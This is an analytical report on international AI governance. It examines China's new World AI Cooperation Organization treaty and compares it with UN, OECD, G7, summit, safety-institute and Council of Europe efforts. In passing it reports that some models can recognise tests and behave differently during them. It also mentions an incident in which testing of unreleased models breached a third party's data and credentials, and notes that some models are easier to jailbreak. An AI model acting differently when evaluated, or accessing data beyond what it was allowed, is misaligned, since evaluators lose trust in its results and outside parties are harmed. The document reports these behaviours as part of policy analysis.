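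China also has an advantage in drafting. Most members have few officials who can judge a technical standard for testing AI models, while China has many, as well as companies that already know which standard they want. If a Chinese team brings the only complete draft, Togo can use its equal vote to accept or reject it, but the vote doesn't help Togo write an alternative.

Every member has some protection before a vote, because one determined government can hold up a decision while members are still seeking consensus. But someone, probably the chairperson, has to declare that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. The election of the first chairperson and the choice of the first head of the Secretariat may therefore be better evidence of the balance of power than the voting formula.

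### Money (Article 9)

WAICO's members pay annual contributions. Other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can also contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services.

The agreement bases members' dues on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union sorts its members into ten classes, from 50 contribution units down to one, with an extra class of half a unit for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the reason for choosing this model unclear.

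The scale compresses the differences between members' dues. A country in the top class pays 100 times as much as one in the lowest, whereas China's share of the UN's regular budget is about 20,000 times the smallest share. If China took the top class, at 50 units, and the other 37 members averaged three units each, the total would be 161 units. China would then pay 31% of the dues, although it has roughly two thirds of the members' combined economic output.

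That would look balanced, but dues from such members would be small. If each unit were worth $50,000, the scale would raise about $8 million a year, enough for a modest office and some conferences. Anything larger would need voluntary contributions, most of which would probably come from the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Donors usually choose how their contributions are spent. The Council can refuse a gift, but poorer members would have little reason to vote against one such as a free data centre.

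The right to earn revenue could also create a conflict of interest, because an organisation that introduces ministries to suppliers and takes a fee from the resulting project benefits from the sale. The financial regulations, which the Council has not yet written, could separate the introductions from the fees.

### Who signed, and who stayed out (Article 10)

Membership is open to all states, subject to the Council's approval, and the agreement sets no criteria. Twenty-nine states signed in July, and eight more followed two weeks later. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven the next day. This table uses SESEC's regions, which place Russia in Asia, and lists the most populous countries first.

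| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
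| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37, but by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is generous, since they have about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world's population. More than two fifths of those people live in China.

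The delegates varied in seniority. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also its minister for AI, and Indonesia sent the minister who coordinates its economic policy. According to Brasil de Fato, Brazil sent Esther Dweck, whose ministry manages the civil service. Vietnam had the chargé d'affaires at its Beijing embassy sign. Seniority is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since a chargé may have been the only person available, but it suggests that some governments saw joining as a major diplomatic choice and others saw the organization as a useful programme.

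Many more governments came to Shanghai than signed. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, which opened the day after the signing ceremony. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, gave a speech there about online fraud, but Thailand is not on the list of members. Hárs calls its absence a mystery, given how close Thailand and China have become.

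He finds the other absences easier to explain. The Philippines has a long dispute with China over the South China Sea. India has poor relations with China and worse ones with Pakistan, a founding member, and Indian officials have looked to European regulation as a model. The EU has its own AI Act and a different idea of what rules are for. South Korea, Australia and New Zealand stayed out along with the United States and Japan.

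Absences from the Global South matter more, because WAICO offers to represent it. Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Argentina, Bangladesh, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were missing from SESEC's list in August. The two Gulf states have spent heavily on data centres and could have given WAICO a source of money and computing power other than China. Hárs found the turnout of ten African states surprisingly low, given how much influence China has there. Three more African states have signed since.

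### Entry into force and withdrawal (Articles 15 and 17)

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, far fewer than the 60 that the High Seas Treaty needed. China ratified first, through a one-sentence decision by its legislature's standing committee that attaches no reservations (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026).

Russia's government followed on 18 November by publishing a decree that accepts the agreement and orders the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and presumably counts once China has received the notice. Apparently no third country had ratified or accepted the treaty by early December, so it was still one country short of the number it needed.

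Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty that makes an organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The cabinet consented to WAICO by decree instead, so Moscow evidently does not expect the Council's decisions to bind it legally.

The Council cannot formally meet until the treaty is in force, so until then WAICO can have no elected chairperson or approved budget. SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership, and WAICO was still not operating in November.

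*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that AI governance cannot wait because the technology is moving faster than the rules and developing countries have far too little representation in making them. China ratified in under four months to set an example.

A low threshold suits that aim, but it carries a risk for the other members. If Belarus were the third to ratify, then China, Russia and Belarus could hold the first Council meeting and adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues before Brazil and Indonesia joined. Brazil and Indonesia could change those rules later with a two-thirds majority, but defending an existing rule is easier than passing a new one. China could avoid the problem by waiting for more ratifications before it calls the meeting. Magliveras sees a different danger, that membership might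 stay so small that WAICO's future would be in doubt.

A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid dues. Because WAICO imposes few duties, a government that left would lose little beyond the host's goodwill.

### What China has promised, and what members want

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: capacity building for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN's work on AI. Xi has made the concrete promises so far. Caixin Global, in a machine-written summary of its own report, lists the 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI, and Mazu, an early-warning system for dangerous weather, which China would install in 30 countries.

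These are Chinese programmes, and countries can benefit without joining WAICO. The training places are for developing countries in general. China has not said it will reserve them for WAICO's other 37 members, which would give each about 27 a year. The centres are to be joint ventures with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN and the BRICS countries. Their members include Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and India, none of which was on the August list.

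In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Slovak institute for Asian studies, therefore describes WAICO as mostly a framework for things China was already doing country by country. A recent Belarusian agreement, which needed no Council decision, fits her description. *Pertsov* (2026), from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, reports that the country's academy of sciences agreed in September to set up a joint AI laboratory with China's Jilin University.

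WAICO could still be useful if it only houses separate projects. A small ministry that must negotiate separately with Beijing over training, weather software and language models could instead deal with one office and compare terms with other members. WAICO could also publish what each project cost and whether it worked, which bilateral aid agreements often leave out. The agreement allows for all of this, but members would have to ask for it.

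Some governments are asking for more than training. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Caixin's list of pledges includes neither. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, wanted AI governance to cover the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors, and offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. Vladimir Pertsov, a senior official in the Belarusian president's administration, asked for all members to exchange methods, technology and legal practice. He also welcomed the planned centres as places to develop common standards, which critics abroad see as a danger.

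### How open is it?

Chinese officials and scholars present WAICO as open to everyone, and the treaty supports them on membership. The treaty has no ideological test, no minimum income and no weighted votes. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from CISS at Tsinghua University, presents WAICO as a way to strengthen the voice of the Global South and discusses whether the United States and China could cooperate through it. The United States would need the Council's approval to join, though the Council would find it awkward to refuse.

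Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, and that these activities slowly define what counts as good practice. He thinks China wants to make state control of information normal, under the name of sovereignty. WAICO could succeed at this without replacing any other body, because its members could carry the same ideas into the UN and elsewhere. Caster admits that China's leadership here is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

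His mechanism is believable, but nobody can observe it yet because WAICO has trained no officials and issued no standards. It also depends on what the courses teach. China has the expertise to teach officials how to test a medical chatbot in Swahili, which would be useful, but also how to detect "harmful" political content, which could help them censor it. Publishing the course materials would do much to show what officials are being taught.

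Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread through open-weight models rather than Council votes. Ministries adopt these models because they are cheap and permissively licensed, and the models reflect their developers' choices about safety and acceptable speech. If she is right, Chinese norms could spread even in countries that never join WAICO, and a member that used the organization to demand better testing might reduce the risk. She notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than Western ones, and that shared safety standards could help correct this. Article 2 gives members a basis for pursuing that benefit.

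The criticism that WAICO lacks human-rights language is fair. Hárs found nothing on human rights in the statements about WAICO except references to safe use. The purposes in Article 2 are "human-centric" and "ethical", words with no settled legal meaning. WAICO does uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights. But the Charter also protects states from interference in their domestic affairs, and a government accused of misusing facial recognition would cite that protection.

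Membership does not prevent a country from accepting stricter rules elsewhere. Georgia signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in September 2024, nearly two years before it signed the WAICO agreement, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Georgia has not ratified the convention, so its example shows only that the two agreements are legally compatible. The EU ratified the convention in May 2026.

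The claim that members joined because they owe China money is weaker. Debt may have helped to persuade some governments, but it cannot explain the whole list of members. Hárs writes that Ethiopia and Kenya, deep in debt for Chinese-built railways and other projects, had little choice but to repay favours. Zambia, Laos and Pakistan fit the same pattern. But Angola, which has borrowed more from China than any other African country, had not signed by August, and neither had Sri Lanka or Djibouti. Brazil, Indonesia and Oman did sign, though none of them is in anything like Ethiopia's position.

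It can also be rational for an indebted government to join, because signing costs little, the dues should be low and the possible gains are real. Blablová also thought China looked like the steadier partner of the two AI powers after Washington suddenly restricted access to Anthropic's models in June. China's own draft export rules, published in October, have since narrowed that difference.

Much of WAICO's appeal depends on cheap Chinese models, whose future is commercially uncertain. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, points out in the same collection that a company that gives its weights away cannot charge much for their use, since anyone else can offer the same service. Fierce competition has kept Chinese developers' profits very low. If they stopped publishing weights to earn more, WAICO would lose its most useful resource even if no government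 restricted it.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a precedent

According to Hárs, China tends to work within existing international organisations where it can gain influence, such as the World Health Organization, and to build parallel institutions where Western governments will not give up control, as at the International Monetary Fund. The best-known parallel institution is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends for roads, power lines and water systems.

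Xi proposed the bank in October 2013. The United States urged its allies to stay away, but Britain applied in March 2015 and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon followed. The bank began work in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including India. Japan and the United States have never joined.

China has much more formal power in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank than in WAICO. It holds a little over 26% of the bank's votes, and major decisions need 75%, so it can veto them alone. Both of the bank's presidents have been Chinese. The bank's communications chief, a Canadian, resigned in 2023, alleging that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this, and Canada suspended its participation.

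The bank has still acted with some independence from Chinese foreign policy, even though China founded it, hosts it and can block decisions. India, a rival of China, became its largest borrower, and it has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank, under the World Bank's rules. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it put its business with Russia and Belarus on hold, although both were friendly to Beijing.

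The New Development Bank, set up by the BRICS countries, is closer to WAICO in form. It is also headquartered in Shanghai, and its five founders have equal votes and no veto. None of its presidents has been Chinese. It too suspended new business in Russia in 2022.

Both banks had a reason for caution that WAICO lacks. They raise money by selling bonds, and investors demand higher interest if they suspect the banks lend for political reasons. The AIIB also had rich European members who could complain and withdraw their capital. WAICO sells no bonds, and its richest members after China are Russia and Brazil.

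The bank also offered definite benefits, with $100 billion of capital and construction contracts for its members' companies. Its founding agreement needed ten ratifications from states holding at least half of the capital, and 17 states had ratified it within six months of the signing. WAICO had only two ratifications nearly five months after its own signing.

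## Existing forums and their limits

Governments already discuss AI at the UN, the OECD, the G7, BRICS and a series of summits, and through a network of testing institutes. The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI. A new body such as WAICO is justified only if these efforts leave something important undone.

Four questions help to compare them:

1. Who takes part, and do they include the United States and China?
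2. Can it bind anyone, or only make declarations?
3. Can it see inside the leading laboratories? Anyone can read the safety documents a company publishes, and a few government institutes can test a model before release if the company agrees. Hardly any outsiders can examine the weights, the training records or the models a company uses only internally.
4. How fast can it act?

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can finish doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times as long in a year, so a forum that meets annually faces quite different technology each time.

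### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI governance. The resolution passed without a vote, so the United States did not formally oppose either one at that stage. Both are limited to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, which can inform policy but not prescribe it. It can also issue briefs on particular subjects.

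Under the resolution, Secretary-General Guterres had to publish an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or employer, UN staff could not serve, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). His list covered 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

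The United States then demanded a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The US representative called the Panel and the yearly meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

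No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the outcome by voting against it. The two American scientists took their seats because they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their government. This lets the UN draw on a country's expertise without its government's consent, which would be impossible in a body that made rules.

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. It found that outsiders know too little about frontier models. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release. Government experts mainly see the test results that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine.

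Even with better access, an outside examiner could get a misleading result, because some models can recognise a test and might behave differently during it. Researchers are developing ways to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity, but they can use these on a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access than most evaluators now get.

The Panel cannot demand that access. Its job is to summarise others' research, so it depends on the same published documents and voluntary disclosures that it criticises. It also found little evidence about which rules work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' codes of ethics, and concluded that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

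Critics have questioned the Panel's working methods. At the February vote, Britain urged the members to publish rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. In July, Virginia Dignum and four colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the Panel's independence. The members say the report reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point, but readers cannot tell from this where the members disagreed.

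The UN took a long time to create the Panel, which then wrote its report quickly. Governments agreed to create the Panel in September 2024, 21 months before the report appeared. If the study's doubling rate held over those 21 months, the tasks AI systems could finish became 8 to 38 times as long. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups take part. Topics include safety, human rights, open models and the gaps between countries. The Panel also presents its findings there.

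El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that all 193 UN members attended, but the figure of 163 is more reliable because it comes from the co-chairs' summary.

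That summary was the session's main product. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries build their own capacity and do not merely gain access to it.
- Countries need more investment and cooperation to close gaps in computing power, data and skills.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and protect children in particular.
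- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to the four areas in the summary, but none formally accepted them, because the co-chairs, not governments, wrote it. Guterres had asked for "red lines", meaning limits that nobody may cross, alongside safety, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026), but the summary's four areas include no specific limit.

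The second session, in New York in May 2027, may produce something firmer, because its co-chairs have to negotiate "common understandings" with governments on the priorities for international AI governance. These would still not be legally binding, but states would have agreed on the wording. The understandings would then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. During that review, the Assembly can decide whether to continue both bodies.

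Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at a Brookings Institution discussion two weeks after the Geneva session saw it as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. At a meeting of campaigners and officials in Geneva on 8 July, people complained that they could not tell how their contributions affected outcomes, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Both the praise and the criticism seem fair, since a delegate from a small country could speak to dozens of ministers and hear from members of the Panel, but went home with no decision to carry out.

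### Other parts of the UN

Magliveras argues that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding law, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. This is true of the Panel and the Dialogue, but the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member and can meet within hours. It has held three formal meetings on AI and adopted nothing, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. Any of its five permanent members could also veto action against a dangerous AI project.

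UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. All 193 of its members at the time accepted it, including China. The recommendation opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, but it is not legally binding, and some governments that accepted it have continued such surveillance. UNESCO helps countries review their laws and skills, and members report to it on their progress. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

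The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, sets technical standards that are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. It also runs the yearly AI for Good summit, where around 170 countries were represented in July 2025 (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). A year later the ITU helped launch a commission of about 44 people, including presidents, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It gives some poorer governments direct contact with the companies that sell chips and models, but no right to inspect them.

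### The OECD and the G7

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Its AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, call for AI to be transparent, secure and respectful of human rights. They have no legal force, but lawmakers have borrowed from them. For example, the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, which helps determine which products the Act covers.

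Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 as a place for governments and experts to work on practical projects. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work, forming a group with 44 members. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to it and have also signed the WAICO agreement. India is also a member, but China is not.

The G7 started its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and had a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by October, which is fast for diplomacy. The code asks companies to test their models, report serious incidents and protect their weights from theft. Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they follow it, and the OECD publishes their answers. Tanner and colleagues report that an updated version of the questionnaire draws on additional sources of data. Still, it mainly shows what companies are willing to say about themselves,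 and no inspector checks the answers.

G7 leaders have unusual access to the people who run the AI laboratories. At Évian in June 2026 they held a formal session with AI executives, only the second time in the group's 52 years that a summit had included such a session with business leaders, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026). Leaders can question executives directly there, but they can check the answers only through their own governments.

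### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The series has grown since then, but later hosts have shifted its focus away from such harm.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
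| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI states |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | None of the leading AI states |

The Seoul ministers promised to work out when a model's risks would be severe enough to need special measures, and companies made separate commitments there. Britain rejected the Paris text because it thought the text was too vague about global governance and included too little about national security. The United States had its own objections. Britain, the United States and China all signed the New Delhi declaration. According to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations* (2026), Bangladesh,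 Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit.

The New Delhi text was easier to sign because it relied on voluntary initiatives. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* criticises the Paris and New Delhi summits for a "clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation". *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) is more positive and says that New Delhi brought developing countries' priorities into the global discussion. They can both be right, since a minister from Bangladesh may reasonably care more about computing power than about a loss of control in a Californian laboratory. But the summit was meant to address that risk, and it now spends less time on it.

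The summits have no treaty, permanent secretariat or budget, so each host can set a new agenda. This let Britain organise Bletchley within months, but it also means nobody is responsible for checking whether governments kept their promises from the previous summit. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027.

### The safety institutes

National institutes that test AI models come closest to having inside access to the leading laboratories. Britain set one up in 2023 and the United States soon followed. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share evaluation data, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and other governments then made similar agreements. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched an international network.

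The network helps its members improve and compare their tests. In its first joint exercise, experts from several members tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 to see whether their methods gave consistent results. Governments need consistent results to agree on which models are dangerous. But membership does not give Kenya a right to test an unreleased American model.

Access to unreleased models depends on agreements with individual companies. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues explain that a presidential order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement under which the US government can see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and puts the Treasury and two security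 agencies in charge of the arrangement. It is unclear whether their work will connect with the institute's tests.

A thirty-day examination before release is long enough to find many faults, but it would start too late to prevent harm that a model causes during the developer's own earlier tests. Tanner and colleagues report one participant's alarm at a recent incident of this kind, in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

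Neither the network nor the American institute can forbid a release. The US government can act more forcefully through other laws, as it did in June when it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models with one letter, without needing an international meeting.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and the BRICS statement

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national security, and each party can choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

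By June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including every G7 member, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If the remaining four ratifications came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

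The EU's rules make this harder. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) states that only the Union should join, because the treaty covers matters on which its members have given it their powers. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, and its 27 member states do not plan to ratify separately. At least three of the Council of Europe's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine, must therefore ratify. This plan could change if the Union cannot get the 27 votes it wants at the treaty's conference, in which case the European Commission should propose that the member states join as well.

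The treaty adds little to existing EU law, since the EU will implement it only through the AI Act and other EU legislation. It could matter more in a country without such laws. But it has no inspectors, and its conference will mainly interpret the text and make recommendations.

BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for a central role for the UN, respect for national sovereignty and fairer access to technology for developing countries. The statement is not binding and gives no one access to a laboratory. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of it, which is plausible given how much the two have in common. However, several BRICS members that endorsed the statement, including India, did not join WAICO.

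### How many countries are left out

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined which countries took part in seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe treaty, and declarations by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The seven G7 members took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

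That count is out of date, although people still quote it as current. In July 2026, the Panel cited the UN's trade and development body for the claim that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". A few days later, 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. At most about 30 UN members were absent, so even if all of them were among the 118, nearly 90 of the 118 attended.

No one seems to have repeated the count with newer initiatives. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) examines a different question, whether AI policies are gaining ground in the Global South. In 2024, about 75 UN members belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives. Close to 90 countries have signed the New Delhi declaration, so at least a dozen of them must have belonged to none of the seven in 2024. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 75 may not have signed.

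Including the UN Dialogue, the New Delhi summit and WAICO would certainly bring the count of excluded countries below 118. But the new count would be a weaker measure of influence, because these countries have gained entry mostly to forums that decide little. A country that joins the drafting of a treaty has a chance to change the text, while one that attends a two-day meeting with 162 other delegations may get five minutes to speak.

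### Do broad forums have to be weak?

Diplomats often assume that a forum can have many members or strong powers, but not both, because the most reluctant members of a large group can weaken any text. The Dialogue fits this pattern, with 163 delegations and no binding decisions. The summits do too, since the number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while attention to safety declined.

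Sharing access to laboratories also becomes harder as membership grows, because every additional government could leak a company's secrets. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n members would be 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for ten members and 81% for 163. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a company might give its unreleased model to one institute but not to the UN.

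An organisation can partly solve this problem by employing its own inspectors and sending members the inspectors' conclusions without the underlying secrets, as the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to do. The number of people who know the secrets then depends on the size of the staff and need not grow when new members join.

Other cases do not fit the pattern. The G7, BRICS and the OECD are small, but none of their AI texts is binding. A small group of governments can agree quickly but may not want to bind themselves. The EU has almost four times as many members as the G7 and much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and fine companies that break the rules. The Commission can do this because member states had already given the EU courts, officials and lawmaking powers over several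 decades.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest exception. It has 193 parties, including the United States and China, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. Governments negotiated it for more than a decade, and it took effect only in 1997. It suggests that a treaty can be both broad and strong if governments have enough time. Governments also had less to give up than they would with AI, because by the 1990s most armed forces saw little value in chemical weapons, whereas the United States and China both expect AI to bring them wealth and military power.

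The number of members thus matters less than whether the few most important states consent. If the United States and China both agreed to inspections, adding 100 countries that train no frontier models would complicate voting but hardly weaken the inspections. A smaller membership would not help if either refused. No existing forum has obtained both states' consent to inspections, and what they signed in New Delhi contains no commitments that an inspector could check.

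The forums can still divide the work. One participant in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate other institutions through its existing relationships with them. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, went further, calling the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and saying that WAICO would complement it (China Daily, 2026). Coordination would reduce duplication and might help small governments decide where to send their few experts. But it could not give the other institutions the access to laboratories or the binding rules they lack.

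### The forums compared

| Forum | Who takes part | Can it bind? | Can it see inside laboratories? | How fast is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from 37 countries | No | No, it relies on published research and voluntary disclosures | One report a year, plus briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 countries in 2026 | No | No | One meeting a year |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with vetoes | Yes, all UN members | Only if it ordered inspections | Hours, if no veto |
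| UNESCO recommendation | 193 states in 2021, without the US | No | No | Years |
| ITU | Nearly all states | No, its standards are voluntary | No | Months to years |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | 44 members, without China | No | Only through what companies report | Months to years |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven states and the EU | No | Only through companies' own answers | Five months for its code |
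| AI summits | 91 signatories in New Delhi, including the US and China | No | No | One every 6 to 12 months |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China | No | Partly, through some members' agreements with companies | Weeks for a test |
| Council of Europe treaty | 21 signatories, one ratification | Yes, once in force, but only its parties | No | More than two years so far, and not yet in force |
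| BRICS statement | BRICS members, including China and India | No | No | Yearly summits |

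## Why governments resist outside control of AI

The United States and China have both signed voluntary declarations on AI, but neither has agreed to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Governments refuse outside control for four main reasons: they want to make their own rules, they don't want to give up a lead, they expect rivals to cheat, and they fear that a rival will run the institution. A concession that addresses one objection may not address the others.

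### The four reasons

Sovereignty over domestic rules is a government's claim that only its own institutions may decide what is legal on its territory. A government that takes this claim seriously would refuse orders from an AI inspectorate even if a close ally ran it. For example, the United States belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but US law lets the president refuse inspections that might threaten national security.

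A government that leads in AI may refuse outside control because it would lose more than its rivals under a common limit. President Trump, for example, said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a government would oppose almost any authority that could slow it down, but it might accept one that restrained only its rivals. It might also change its mind if it fell behind.

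Governments resist outside control partly because they expect rivals to sign an agreement and then break it in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a huge secret programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to find. AI inspectors would have to find secret projects within months. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped AI development.

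Governments that fear a rival will run the institution worry about who will hire its staff, host its headquarters and write the first draft of its rules.

| Reason | Does it rule out any central authority? | What might change the government's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty over domestic rules | Yes, if the authority's decisions are binding | A right to refuse, or advice instead of orders |
| Unwillingness to give up a lead | Yes, if the authority could slow the leader | Losing the lead, or coming to fear AI more than the rival |
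| Distrust that rivals will comply | No, only one that cannot detect cheating | Better verification |
| Fear that a rival will run it | No, only one the rival controls | A neutral seat and shared control of staff and money |

Officials often give several reasons at once. Sovereignty is the most respectable, so officials can use it to hide the others. A government that rejects only the bodies its rival leads is probably not worried mainly about sovereignty.

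### The American position

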